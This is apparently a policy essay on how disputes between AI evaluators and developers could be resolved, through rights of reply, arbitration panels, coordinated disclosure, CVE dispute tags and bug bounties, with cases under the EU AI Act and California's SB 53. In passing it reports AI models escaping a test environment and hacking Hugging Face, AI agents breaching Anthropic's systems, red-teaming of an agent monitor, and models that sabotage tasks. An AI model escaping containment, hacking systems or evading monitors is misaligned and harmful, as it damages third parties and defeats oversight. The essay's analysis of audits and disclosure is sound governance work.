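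Similarly, the evaluator would receive any further information it asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with the evaluator. Two early assessments show why access matters for disputes. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

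At OpenAI, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A developer that wanted to reject such an investigation's results could argue that the evaluators had misunderstood its systems, and it might be right because of the restrictions it had imposed. Under GovAI's rule, the evaluator would at least know why the developer had refused a request and could answer the objection by pointing to the refusal.

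### Delay, long rebuttals and readers who cannot judge

GAO's upper limit of 30 days for comments looks too long for most AI evaluations, because developers release models quickly. A 30-day comment period would have lasted longer than METR's access to Claude Opus 5.5. For an evaluator that reports every quarter, it would take up a third of each reporting period.

But this is an argument for shorter deadlines for comments. The EU allows one working day to point out factual errors in a credit rating and METR has allowed a week, which is probably enough for a developer to check figures and flag secrets. If the developer needs longer to dispute the interpretation, the evaluator can publish on time and add the reply later. Comments are also not the only source of delay. GAO's chatbot report, dated 16 October, already contained the company letters, but GAO didn't release it until 18 November.

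Another worry is that a company's rebuttal will bury the finding. The company comments in the chatbot report run to about 14 pages, nearly as many as GAO's main account of the test results, but they don't seem to have distracted anyone from the finding. If anything, the companies' letters may have received too little attention. Alder, Mascaro and Siegel all began their articles with GAO's finding and gave the companies' answers later, often in a sentence or two per company.

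The work of answering objections poses a bigger risk to smaller evaluators. GAO has thousands of staff, and answering every point in a hostile letter is part of their job. A nonprofit with a few researchers could lose weeks to a list of 60 objections, most of them trivial, while the developer's lawyers and communications staff prepared the next list. The evaluator could protect itself by agreeing in advance to print the reply in full but answer only the objections that, if correct, would change a conclusion. It would still have to decide which objections met that test, and the developer might dispute those decisions too.

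A developer can also use its advance copy to publish its own account first. Developers usually have a much larger audience than evaluators, and journalists may treat the later report as old news. Agreeing on a publication time for both texts would address this, as long as the evaluator could publish immediately if the developer broke the agreement.

A harder objection to answer is that ordinary readers can't judge between two experts. In some disputes they don't have to. In the argument over refusals in the chatbot tests, the two sides were answering different questions, and printing both answers made that clear. Readers can also learn from what a reply does not dispute. Anthropic's concession that a determined tester can get harmful content is more informative than a general assurance about safety, because a company has little reason to concede such a point unless it is true.

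Specialists can use the exchange even when the public can't. A researcher who reads that a developer blames a low score on the test software knows what to check next, and a legislator can ask both sides about that claim at a hearing. The two versions of METR's review of Anthropic's February report served such readers.

All of this depends on readers having evidence they can check. When the two sides disagree about confidential records, even an expert outsider can judge the printed statements only by each side's reputation, so a third party would have to read the records.

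## The view that an independent body should decide

A body that neither side controls could read the confidential records and rule on the dispute. Supporters of this approach rely on the legal principle that no one should judge their own case. A developer that rejects a finding may have a product launch at stake, while the auditor has a reputation to protect and may be reluctant to admit that it misread a transcript or set up a test badly.

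A printed reply also leaves the question open. That may not bother readers who only want to understand the disagreement, but it's a problem for anyone who has to act on the finding, such as a company deciding whether to release a model. It's also a problem when a legal duty depends on the finding. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that from 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits covering catastrophic risks. If an auditor reports a serious failing and the company denies it, the state can't act on both accounts.

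Without an agreed procedure, some of these disputes could end up in court. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that auditors usually have far less money than developers and might fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell after an honest finding. Arbitration, in which both sides agree to accept a neutral third party's decision, would probably be quicker and cheaper, and would make it easier to keep secrets out of the public record.

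### Three proposals for hearing disputes

Three proposals for auditing AI include some way to contest an auditor's decision. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and GovAI, set out a general plan for auditing frontier developers. Kalkar and colleagues write about independent verification organisations, licensed expert bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question a developer's staff to find out whether they understand the research their AI tools are producing.

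| Proposal | Who decides | Who pays | What a party can contest | What a ruling changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | An arbitrator or, later, an oversight body | Not specified | Access, findings and redactions | Not specified |
| Kalkar and colleagues, on access | A neutral arbitration authority | Not specified | An evaluator's request for information | The company must comply, or may offer a substitute; the decision is final and legally binding |
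| Kalkar and colleagues, on findings | Evaluators who took no part in the original work | A reserve within a compulsory fund that companies pay into | The technical or substantive basis of a finding | The panel adds an expert opinion, and unresolved points stay in the record |
| Bodkin and colleagues | A review board: a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team | Not specified | The findings of an audit report | The board can revise the result, which may lift a pause on a release |

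### When a company refuses access

Disputes over access come first because an evaluator that can't see the evidence may have no finding to defend. Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to resolve them quickly, so that a company can't stall an audit by arguing about its scope. If the company still refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as a sign that the missing evidence would have counted against the company.

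Suppose an evaluator asks for a month of logs from the system that monitors a company's AI agents, and the company declines. The evaluator could report that it couldn't confirm that the monitoring works, or go further and conclude that the monitoring probably has gaps. Brundage and colleagues cite two standards for auditing company accounts as precedents, but these mostly support the more cautious statement. Under both standards, an auditor that can't get enough evidence qualifies its opinion or declines to give one. It gives an adverse opinion only when it has evidence that the accounts are seriously wrong.

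The stronger inference is fair only if the company had no good reason to refuse, and the two sides will often disagree about that too. Brundage and colleagues therefore pair adverse inference with arbitration. Kalkar and colleagues would let the evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a company can't pass by withholding records. Reporting insufficient evidence seems the better default because it is accurate whatever the company's reason for refusing.

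Kalkar and colleagues also describe how a ruling on access would work. Before testing, the evaluator writes a plan stating its question, methods and the evidence it needs. An oversight body checks that the requests are proportionate. A company that objects to a request must propose an alternative, such as letting the evaluator read the logs on the company's premises instead of sending copies. If the two sides can't agree, the arbitration authority decides whether the alternative is good enough. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule for researchers who request data from large online platforms. A platform that asks to amend a request must suggest other data or another means of access.

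### When a company contests a finding

Brundage and colleagues would give the company a say at defined points in the audit. It could correct errors in a draft, supply evidence the auditor had missed, and respond to preliminary conclusions before the auditor made them final. The auditor would document the company's responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. These steps resemble the GAO's process. If the parties still disagreed, the dispute would go to a further stage, such as arbitration, which must not significantly delay the audit.

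Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration as the last step, but they don't explain how the parties would choose an arbitrator or whether an auditor that lost would have to rewrite its report. If the arbitrator could order a rewrite, a mistaken ruling might remove a correct warning from the public record. That would be worse than publishing the disagreement, which would at least let readers see the warning.

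The panel that Kalkar and colleagues propose avoids this danger because it gives an opinion and doesn't replace the finding. After the final report, the company can fix the problem or dispute the finding with reasons. It sends its documentation to the evaluator and the oversight body, and the evaluator retests the system and checks that any fix hasn't caused new problems. If the company and the evaluator still disagree on a technical point, the fund's administrator chooses a new evaluator or group of evaluators to examine it. The panel sees only the relevant parts of the record, and neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original evaluator can veto its work.

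Kalkar and colleagues adapted the idea from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order an expert review of a financial firm at the firm's expense. They regard findings as "evidence, not verdicts", so their panel can improve the evidence for a release decision, but a regulator, court, insurer or customer would still decide what to do about the model.

A second evaluation would also be expensive. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even a limited audit, lasting several weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. It would therefore be better for a panel to rerun only the contested test.

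A ruling on a comprehension audit would have more immediate consequences. If the staff responsible for a new training method can't explain how it works, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on it, including internal releases. The staff or their managers can appeal to the review board, which examines the notes or recording of the audit meeting and usually hears both sides.

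The board could order a new audit by a different team, but Bodkin and colleagues prefer that the board rely on the original meeting, because staff could study before a second meeting. A disputed model test doesn't have this problem if the developer has kept the exact version the evaluator tested, and rerunning the test can then provide the best evidence available.

Restrictions stay in place during an appeal unless the staff fix the problem or the board revises the finding. If the audit meeting doesn't happen within the time limit, the work is paused as though it had failed. Both rules remove the benefit of delay, but they also mean that a team could lose weeks to an auditor's mistake, so the board should have a deadline, which the proposal does not set. If the board were made up of the developer's own oversight staff, the company would be judging its own case, though Bodkin and colleagues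 designed the audits mainly for external auditors.

### Redactions and an overseer for auditors

Brundage and colleagues would also send disputes over redactions to an arbitrator. These are probably the easiest disputes for a neutral party to settle, because the question is narrow. The arbitrator reads the passage, asks what an attacker or competitor could learn from it, and decides whether the public needs it to understand the conclusion. This might take only days if the passage is a few pages long. In Transluce's pilot, disagreements go instead to OpenAI's executives and a board committee, who aren't neutral.

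In the longer term, Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US regulator of company auditors. It would set government-approved standards, inspect audits, and withdraw accreditation from auditors that did poor work. It could also ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access. It would take over disputes about redactions from arbitrators and might also hear disputes about access.

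An overseer would protect against findings that are too favourable to the developer. The developer has no reason to appeal them, and an evaluator is unlikely to contest its own work. Kalkar and colleagues propose an oversight body that would inspect a random selection of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. If it found an unsupported conclusion, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense.

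### What the EU AI Office can decide

Public authorities in the European Union already have some of these powers. The AI Act allows the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The office can evaluate a model if the documents don't show whether the company is complying with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks (large-scale harms from the most capable models), particularly after a scientific panel of independent experts issues a formal alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation, and can request access to the model through an API or to its source code.

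The Commission can then require the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model for an evaluation, which gives the company a more direct reason to cooperate than the prospect of an adverse inference.

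The company has a right to be heard, and unlike a right of reply in a published report, the process ends in a decision. Before fining the company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it respond. For other measures, the Act applies the EU's general product rules, which normally give a company at least ten working days to comment, except in urgent cases. The company can also challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

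But the AI Office's job is to decide whether a company has met its legal duties, not to arbitrate between evaluators and developers. An evaluator could send its findings to the office as evidence, but the Act gives the evaluator no right to a ruling. A developer also can't ask the office to correct an evaluator's report it considers unfair.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute in California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Fortune (2026) reported that the law applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, so a court ultimately decides whether a company broke the law.

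In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The model was the first that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Midas said the framework required OpenAI to add safeguards against such a model misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added them before the release.

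OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework. It said the safeguards applied only when High cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company's proxy tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

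A court or arbitrator could settle the argument over wording with ordinary legal tools. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the side that drafted it. A similar rule would suit safety frameworks, because the developer writes them and can easily fix ambiguous wording before a release. Without such a rule, a company could test a model first and then explain what its commitment had meant. Midas argued similarly that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before releasing the model.

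The question of autonomy is harder. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Midas argued that the company therefore couldn't prove the model lacked it, especially since a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A panel of experts could check the proxy tests but would have no better measure to replace them. Its answer might depend mostly on whether OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy or Midas had to show that the model had it.

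The appeals in all three proposals are meant for evaluators and the companies they examine, so Midas couldn't have used them to bring this claim. At most, it could have filed a complaint with an oversight body like the one Kalkar and colleagues describe. Under SB 53, Midas depends on the attorney general, whose office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

No public ruling appears to have followed. In September, Midas alleged at least three violations during 2026, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In a second document, published in May to meet SB 53's requirements, OpenAI had promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra listed no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied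 with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The allegation about missing tiers is easier to check than the one in February, since anyone can search a system card for a tier. A court might still have to decide whether OpenAI had promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them.

The attorney general did sue OpenAI in November, but over its models' July cyberattack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that this incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which resembles Midas's argument.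 However, a judgment on the cyberattack might not settle what the February wording required.

The lawsuit also shows how hard it can be for an outside body to get the evidence it needs. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on these allegations.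 But if a state official with subpoena power has to fight for records, a private arbitrator would need very clear contractual rights to obtain them.

### Scarce experts, slow rulings and missing standards

There may not be enough qualified people to hear disputes. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the pool of evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators that developers hire. Many of these people share social networks and have similar views about AI risk. A panel drawn from this pool could easily include the original evaluator's friends or competitors, and the evaluator might judge the panel members' work the following year.

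Some disputes, however, don't need a panel of AI evaluators. A security specialist and a lawyer could settle most disputes over redactions, and an academic statistician could decide whether a sample was large enough. Experience with frontier models matters most when the parties disagree about how to bring out a model's abilities. Reserving people with that experience for those cases would ease the shortage, but it wouldn't remove their conflicts of interest.

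Another difficulty is that arbitration may be too slow. Leading labs release models about two months apart on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. An arbitration that took three months might end with a ruling on a model that few people still used. In the extreme case of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI released both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within seven months of Midas's claim.

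What happens before a ruling may therefore matter more than how quickly it comes. Bodkin and colleagues would keep the restrictions in place during an appeal. Similarly, an evaluator could publish a finding on time, mark it as contested and add the ruling later. Some rulings would also stay useful after the model was no longer in use. For example, a decision on what OpenAI's framework required in February would apply to every later model released under the same wording.

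The deciding body could also come under the influence of the companies it judges. A few large developers would appear before it repeatedly, so arbitrators who wanted further appointments might avoid offending them. Kalkar and colleagues would bar companies and evaluators from governing the fund that chooses the panel. Brundage and colleagues recommend that their overseer have several sources of funding and substantial board representation from outside the AI and auditing industries. They would also let several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control the overseer. These safeguards are sensible, but no one has tested them on AI disputes, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions they describe don't exist yet.

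The lack of an agreed standard is probably the most serious objection. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. An arbitrator deciding whether a company's evidence of low risk was "adequate" would therefore have to invent the test. The ruling would have more authority than other experts' opinions, but would not necessarily be better reasoned.

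Kalkar and colleagues suggest separating criteria that evaluators can already verify from those that still lack reliable measurements, and phasing in the second group as methods improve. Arbitrators could divide disputes the same way. They could rule on whether a company owed an evaluator access, whether a passage was sensitive, whether the evaluator followed its plan and whether a factual claim was correct, but decline to rule on whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A company's board or a regulator would then have to decide about the release while experts still disagreed.

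## The view that publication deadlines and open retesting should decide

Security researchers often publish findings that software companies dispute, and usually no one has to rule on who is right. This works when the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) can delay publication only for a limited time, and other people can check the claim on their own copy of the software. Other researchers are then likely to contradict a vendor that wrongly denies a flaw or a researcher who reports one that doesn't exist.

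Applied to AI, this approach would avoid some of the problems with an independent body, because no one would have to appoint a panel, pay it or wait for its decision.

### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor first and publishes after a set period. The finder can deal with the vendor directly or ask for help from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University.

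If CERT/CC accepts a case, it tries to contact the vendor, which can log in to a shared online system, read the report and check its accuracy. If the vendor replies and a fix is needed, CERT/CC helps it develop and test one. CERT/CC also notifies "downstream" vendors, whose own products contain the flawed software, and tries to get the fix to them privately before the flaw becomes public.

The vendor and the finder usually see a draft one or two weeks before publication and can comment on it. But as CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains, CERT/CC has the final say over what appears on its website and sometimes decides not to publish. The vendor and the finder typically publish their own accounts too, so none of the three has to agree with the others' wording.

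CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default publication deadline of 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. The policy is meant to balance the public's need to know about flaws with vendors' need for time to respond. CERT/CC may publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the fix requires a change to an established standard. Vendors can also negotiate a different date. Ignoring the report doesn't extend the deadline, because CERT/CC counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact the vendor. If a vendor never replies, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes.

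Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details. The Record (2021) reported that the extra time lets users install the fix, which can take days or weeks in complex corporate networks.

In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial in which it would tell the public about each report within about a week of sending it (Willis, 2025). The notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but doesn't describe the flaw. The main aim is to shorten the time downstream vendors take to adopt a fix once the original vendor has one. The security writer Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the change (Schneier on Security, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025). One drawback is that customers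 learn that a product may have a flaw, but not how serious it is or whether the vendor agrees.

AI evaluators could use the same kind of notice against silent exit, a developer's right to quit an assessment unannounced. If the evaluator announced the developer's name and a publication date at the start, people would notice when no report appeared. The developer would have to agree to this in its contract, and one that wanted the option of a silent exit would probably refuse.

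There is some evidence that deadlines work for software. In 2020, Google said that vendors took no more than 90 days to fix 97.7% of the flaws Project Zero reported, according to Security Magazine. This is Google's own figure, and it doesn't show how quickly vendors would have acted without a deadline, but it suggests that Project Zero seldom has to publish an unfixed flaw. Under the policy announced that year, if a fix only partly works, the team tells the vendor what is still wrong and adds the details to the original report, but doesn't set a new deadline. A vendor therefore can't keep postponing publication by releasing inadequate fixes.

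### When a vendor denies the flaw

A deadline determines when a finding is published, but the vendor may still dispute the finding. The CVE catalogue, an international list of publicly known software flaws, each with its own identification number, has a procedure for such disputes.

Nearly 500 organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue the records, according to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects*. Some are vendors that issue records for their own products, so a vendor can be the first to decide whether a complaint about its software deserves a record.

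Many disputes start because people disagree about what counts as a flaw. The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, an older guide, says, "One person's vulnerability is another person's security hardening opportunity". Suppose a program lets any administrator run any command on a server. A researcher may see a way to take over the machine, while the vendor replies that administrators are supposed to have that power. They could agree on how the program works and still disagree about whether to list this as a vulnerability. Disputes over what an AI finding means are often similar.

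The objection can come from the vendor or another "authoritative entity", as NIST, the US standards agency that maintains a database built on CVE records, puts it. The objector first sends its reasons to the authority that issued the record, which updates the record if it finds them valid. If it doesn't, or if the objector is unhappy with the update, the objector can escalate the dispute to the organisation that supervises the authority and then to the level above, repeating the same steps each time. A Council of Roots, made up of the supervising organisations, can intervene at the end and decide what the record should contain. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, a separate authority of last resort also marks a record as "disputed" if the issuing authority won't change it despite a valid objection.

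So the catalogue does have judges, but their job is to decide what the record contains, and they can leave the disagreement about the flaw itself open. The disputed tag means that someone with relevant knowledge contests the flaw, not that the flaw is imaginary. If an entry is entirely wrong, the issuer can reject it instead. CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*, a podcast episode with three members of the programme's board, discusses this difference and notes that a disputed tag can be temporary or indefinite.

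The tag is much more useful with an explanation. VulDB, a database that also issues CVE records, asks objectors for a short statement with proof and adds their reasoning to the public entry. A company that uses the software can then read both sides and test the flaw on its own systems, or install the fix if that is easy.

A case in the CVE Board's minutes shows how the procedure can work when the vendor is also an issuing authority. A researcher reported a flaw to the vendor, and they disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability. Another issuing authority took the researcher's case to MITRE, the nonprofit at the top of that part of the hierarchy. MITRE put the two authorities in contact, and the one that had raised the dispute eventually added the flaw to the catalogue despite the vendor's disagreement.

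Plugin Vulnerabilities (2023), a security firm, called the procedure broken after looking into a claimed flaw in a plugin for WordPress, the website software. The original report lacked the details needed to check whether the flaw existed or the developer had fixed it, and the changes to the code suggested that there might never have been one. The firm had hoped to find out through the dispute process, since incomplete information is one of the official grounds for a dispute. This is one company's complaint about one case, but a tag saying that someone disputes a record doesn't help readers much if the record lacks the detail needed to repeat the test.

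### Bug bounties and mediation

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which invite outsiders to look for flaws and pay them for the ones they report. A platform such as HackerOne often hosts the programme, and its staff may mediate if the researcher and the company disagree about, for instance, whether a flaw is real or how much it is worth. A mediator can get a company to reread a report it dismissed too quickly, but mediation depends on persuasion, and the company normally keeps the final decision.

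Anthropic's bug bounty rules of May 2026 show how many decisions a company can reserve for itself. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to evaluate it promptly. It decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. It also decides whether the researcher acted in good faith, and its promise not to take legal action covers only researchers who did.

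Anthropic's rules on publication differ from CERT/CC's in an important way. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it tells them not to disclose even the existence of a flaw until they have its written confirmation, and its own rules set no deadline for giving it, though they refer researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines. To qualify for legal protection, a report must also be "unconditional" and free of threats. It's unclear whether a researcher who announced a 90-day deadline in the first email, as Project Zero does, would meet that requirement.

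Some of this is reasonable, because a company shouldn't have to negotiate with someone who demands money for silence, and publishing a flaw too early can hurt customers. But a deadline protects the finder only if the finder can publish without the company's consent. A bug bounty that requires written confirmation before publication and sets no time limit is closer to developer approval than to coordinated disclosure.

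These rules also exclude most of what AI evaluators study. The programme covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Anthropic asks people to report jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), harmful content and similar problems by email instead.

### Flaw reports and disputed results in AI

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed adapting the security system to general-purpose AI. Researchers would file standard flaw reports, so that a company could more easily reproduce a problem and decide how urgent it was. Companies would run disclosure programmes covering a broad range of flaws, including harmful model behaviour, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules. A shared disclosure centre would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

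The shared centre would be especially useful because the same jailbreak often works on models from several companies. If a researcher reports it to only one company, that company may deny that it matters while the others remain exposed. With a shared centre, several developers could test the claim independently. If three reproduced the problem, the fourth would find it harder to argue that the researcher was wrong.

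The centre would also have to sort good reports from bad ones, and AI has made bad ones easy to produce. Anthropic's bounty rules allow it to close false or merely theoretical reports written by AI, and require researchers to validate every flaw themselves. Under its rules for reporting flaws in other people's software, Anthropic aims to have humans review the reports and to send them at a pace that maintainers can handle. Evaluators would do well to accept similar limits, because a developer with 500 unchecked reports to answer has a fair excuse for missing a deadline.

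*Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project for collecting AI evaluation results in a common format, keeps a disputed result in the collection with a flag and allows a second run beside it. This improves on the CVE tag because it lets people add evidence as well as an objection. A developer that thinks an outside evaluator ran its model badly can show the result of running it differently, but can't have the first score removed.

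Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and the developer adds a run that scores 65%. If the records show that the second run gave the model twice as much time, readers can see that both scores may be correct. Without that information, they have no way to choose between the two. Readers should also know who made the second run, since a developer could try ten configurations and submit the best.

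If flags required no justification, a developer could mark every unwelcome result as disputed, and readers would soon learn to ignore the flags, even when the developer was right. A sensible rule would require either a specific reason or a second run for each flag, as VulDB requires an argument with proof.

### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic faced a contested security finding. Cathedral, a startup founded a few months earlier by former DOGE staff, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours, through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, human resources and IT. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral's draft report said the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's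 advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of systems, but said that Cathedral never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). It also said that Cathedral had overstated what the findings meant for national security. An unnamed official in the Trump administration was more alarmed. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the official as saying that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind.

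These accounts of severity are mostly compatible. Anthropic described what Cathedral didn't reach, and the official worried about what a more capable attacker might do next. Both companies also had reasons for their descriptions. Anthropic wants customers to trust its security. Cathedral sells security, and investors had already valued it at $1.4 billion, so a dramatic finding about a famous company was good publicity.

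The 12-hour figure is easier to examine. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into its own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* concluded that the 12 hours therefore covered only the successful part of the work. If so, the figure is accurate but omits the earlier failed attempts, which readers would want to know about. A time log would probably settle this. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off Cathedral's access the same day.

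The two companies also disagreed about whether Cathedral had followed the rules of research. Cathedral said that it had worked within Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, accessed as little data as possible, and reported its results to Anthropic and the software vendors. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not disclosed all of its testing. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the bug bounty rules.

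The written rules help only partly. Anthropic (2026) had closed its older disclosure programme in May and moved reports to the bug bounty. The older programme expressly excluded systems that other companies own or operate, which seems to rule out much of what Cathedral tested. The bounty rules published that month don't repeat the exclusion, although they describe the programme as covering Anthropic's own infrastructure and code. Under those rules, researchers may do only what is needed to prove that a flaw exists, and may not access communications except by accident. Cathedral's list of internal messages and transcripts seems hard to reconcile with the limit on accessing communications. But much depends on whether the agents opened those records or only showed that they could, and on which rules were in force during the tests.

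Coordinated disclosure worked fairly well here for getting the problem reported. Anthropic learned about the flaws and closed off the access, it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited them, and the public heard from both sides. Open retesting could not help resolve the rest of the dispute. Neither company named the vendors or the flaws, which was sensible, and outsiders can't repeat an intrusion into systems they have no right to enter. To resolve it, someone would have to read both companies' logs. Under the bounty rules, only Anthropic has the authority to decide whether Cathedral acted in good faith.

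### Why AI findings are harder to retest than software flaws

Repeating the same steps on the same version usually reproduces a software flaw, but a model may behave badly in one run and well in the next 50. When Anthropic expanded its bounty for model flaws in 2024, it said it wouldn't accept a single, non-repeatable case of a model revealing credit card information, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). That rule is reasonable for deciding who gets a reward of up to $15,000, but it would be a poor test of whether a safety finding is true, because rare behaviour can matter a great deal in a model that millions of people use.

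Contradicting a claim about rare behaviour can also take many runs. If a model sabotages a task in 1% of runs and the runs are independent, a developer that repeats the test 100 times has about a 37% chance of seeing no sabotage, in which case it could honestly report that it had failed to reproduce the finding. Even after 300 runs, the chance is about 5%. A failure to reproduce a finding is much weaker evidence about a model than about a conventional program. An AI flaw report should therefore state how often the behaviour occurred and in how many attempts, and a developer that disputes it should do the same.

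Another difference is that there may be no patch. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios in 2024 that all deployed models were "jailbreakable to some extent". A developer can train a model further or add a filter, but this may make the behaviour rarer without removing it. The two sides could then disagree about whether the developer had fixed the problem by the deadline. Project Zero's rule on incomplete fixes would help, because the evaluator could publish on the original date and report how much rarer the behaviour had become.

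Publishing a working jailbreak that the developer can't fully block would mainly help attackers, but the evaluator can publish the finding without the prompt, as GAO did with its chatbot tests. Other findings contain nothing an attacker could use. For example, if an evaluator concludes that a company's survey was too small to support its safety claim, the company needs a few days to check the facts, not 90. Software security has long deadlines because vendors have to write and test fixes, so those deadlines shouldn't apply automatically to AI findings that need no fix.

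Project Zero's deadlines would often be too long for AI models, since a developer could easily replace the model within 90 days. The additional 30 days it allows for installing fixes would also make little sense for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can update it for everyone at once. But users who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep running their copy, so the developer can't be sure that a fix will ever reach them.

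However, open-weight models are the easiest to retest, because anyone with enough computing power can run the exact version the evaluator used. If a model is available only through an API, outsiders depend on the developer to keep that version running and unchanged. If a model is unreleased, they can't run the test at all, so a finding about it could stay marked "disputed" indefinitely, and readers would have to decide whom to trust.

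Deadlines don't solve this problem either, because an evaluator with access to an unreleased model has usually signed a contract. Project Zero can publish after 90 days because it doesn't need the vendor's permission. An evaluator that has promised to wait for the developer's approval can't set its own deadline, so the contract would have to include one. The contract could also require the developer to preserve the version the evaluator tested and let a second evaluator run it if the two sides disagree. Only people the developer had admitted could take part in the retest, but someone other than the two parties could at least check the result.

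## How disagreements are settled in financial and platform audits

Companies and their auditors have argued over findings for much longer than AI developers and evaluators have, and the law now governs much of the process. A company whose shares trade on a US stock exchange must publish annual accounts with an independent auditor's opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. The company pays the auditor but has no right to edit the opinion. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002, sets the standards for these audits and inspects the firms that perform them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, oversees the PCAOB.

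### From discussion to the audit committee

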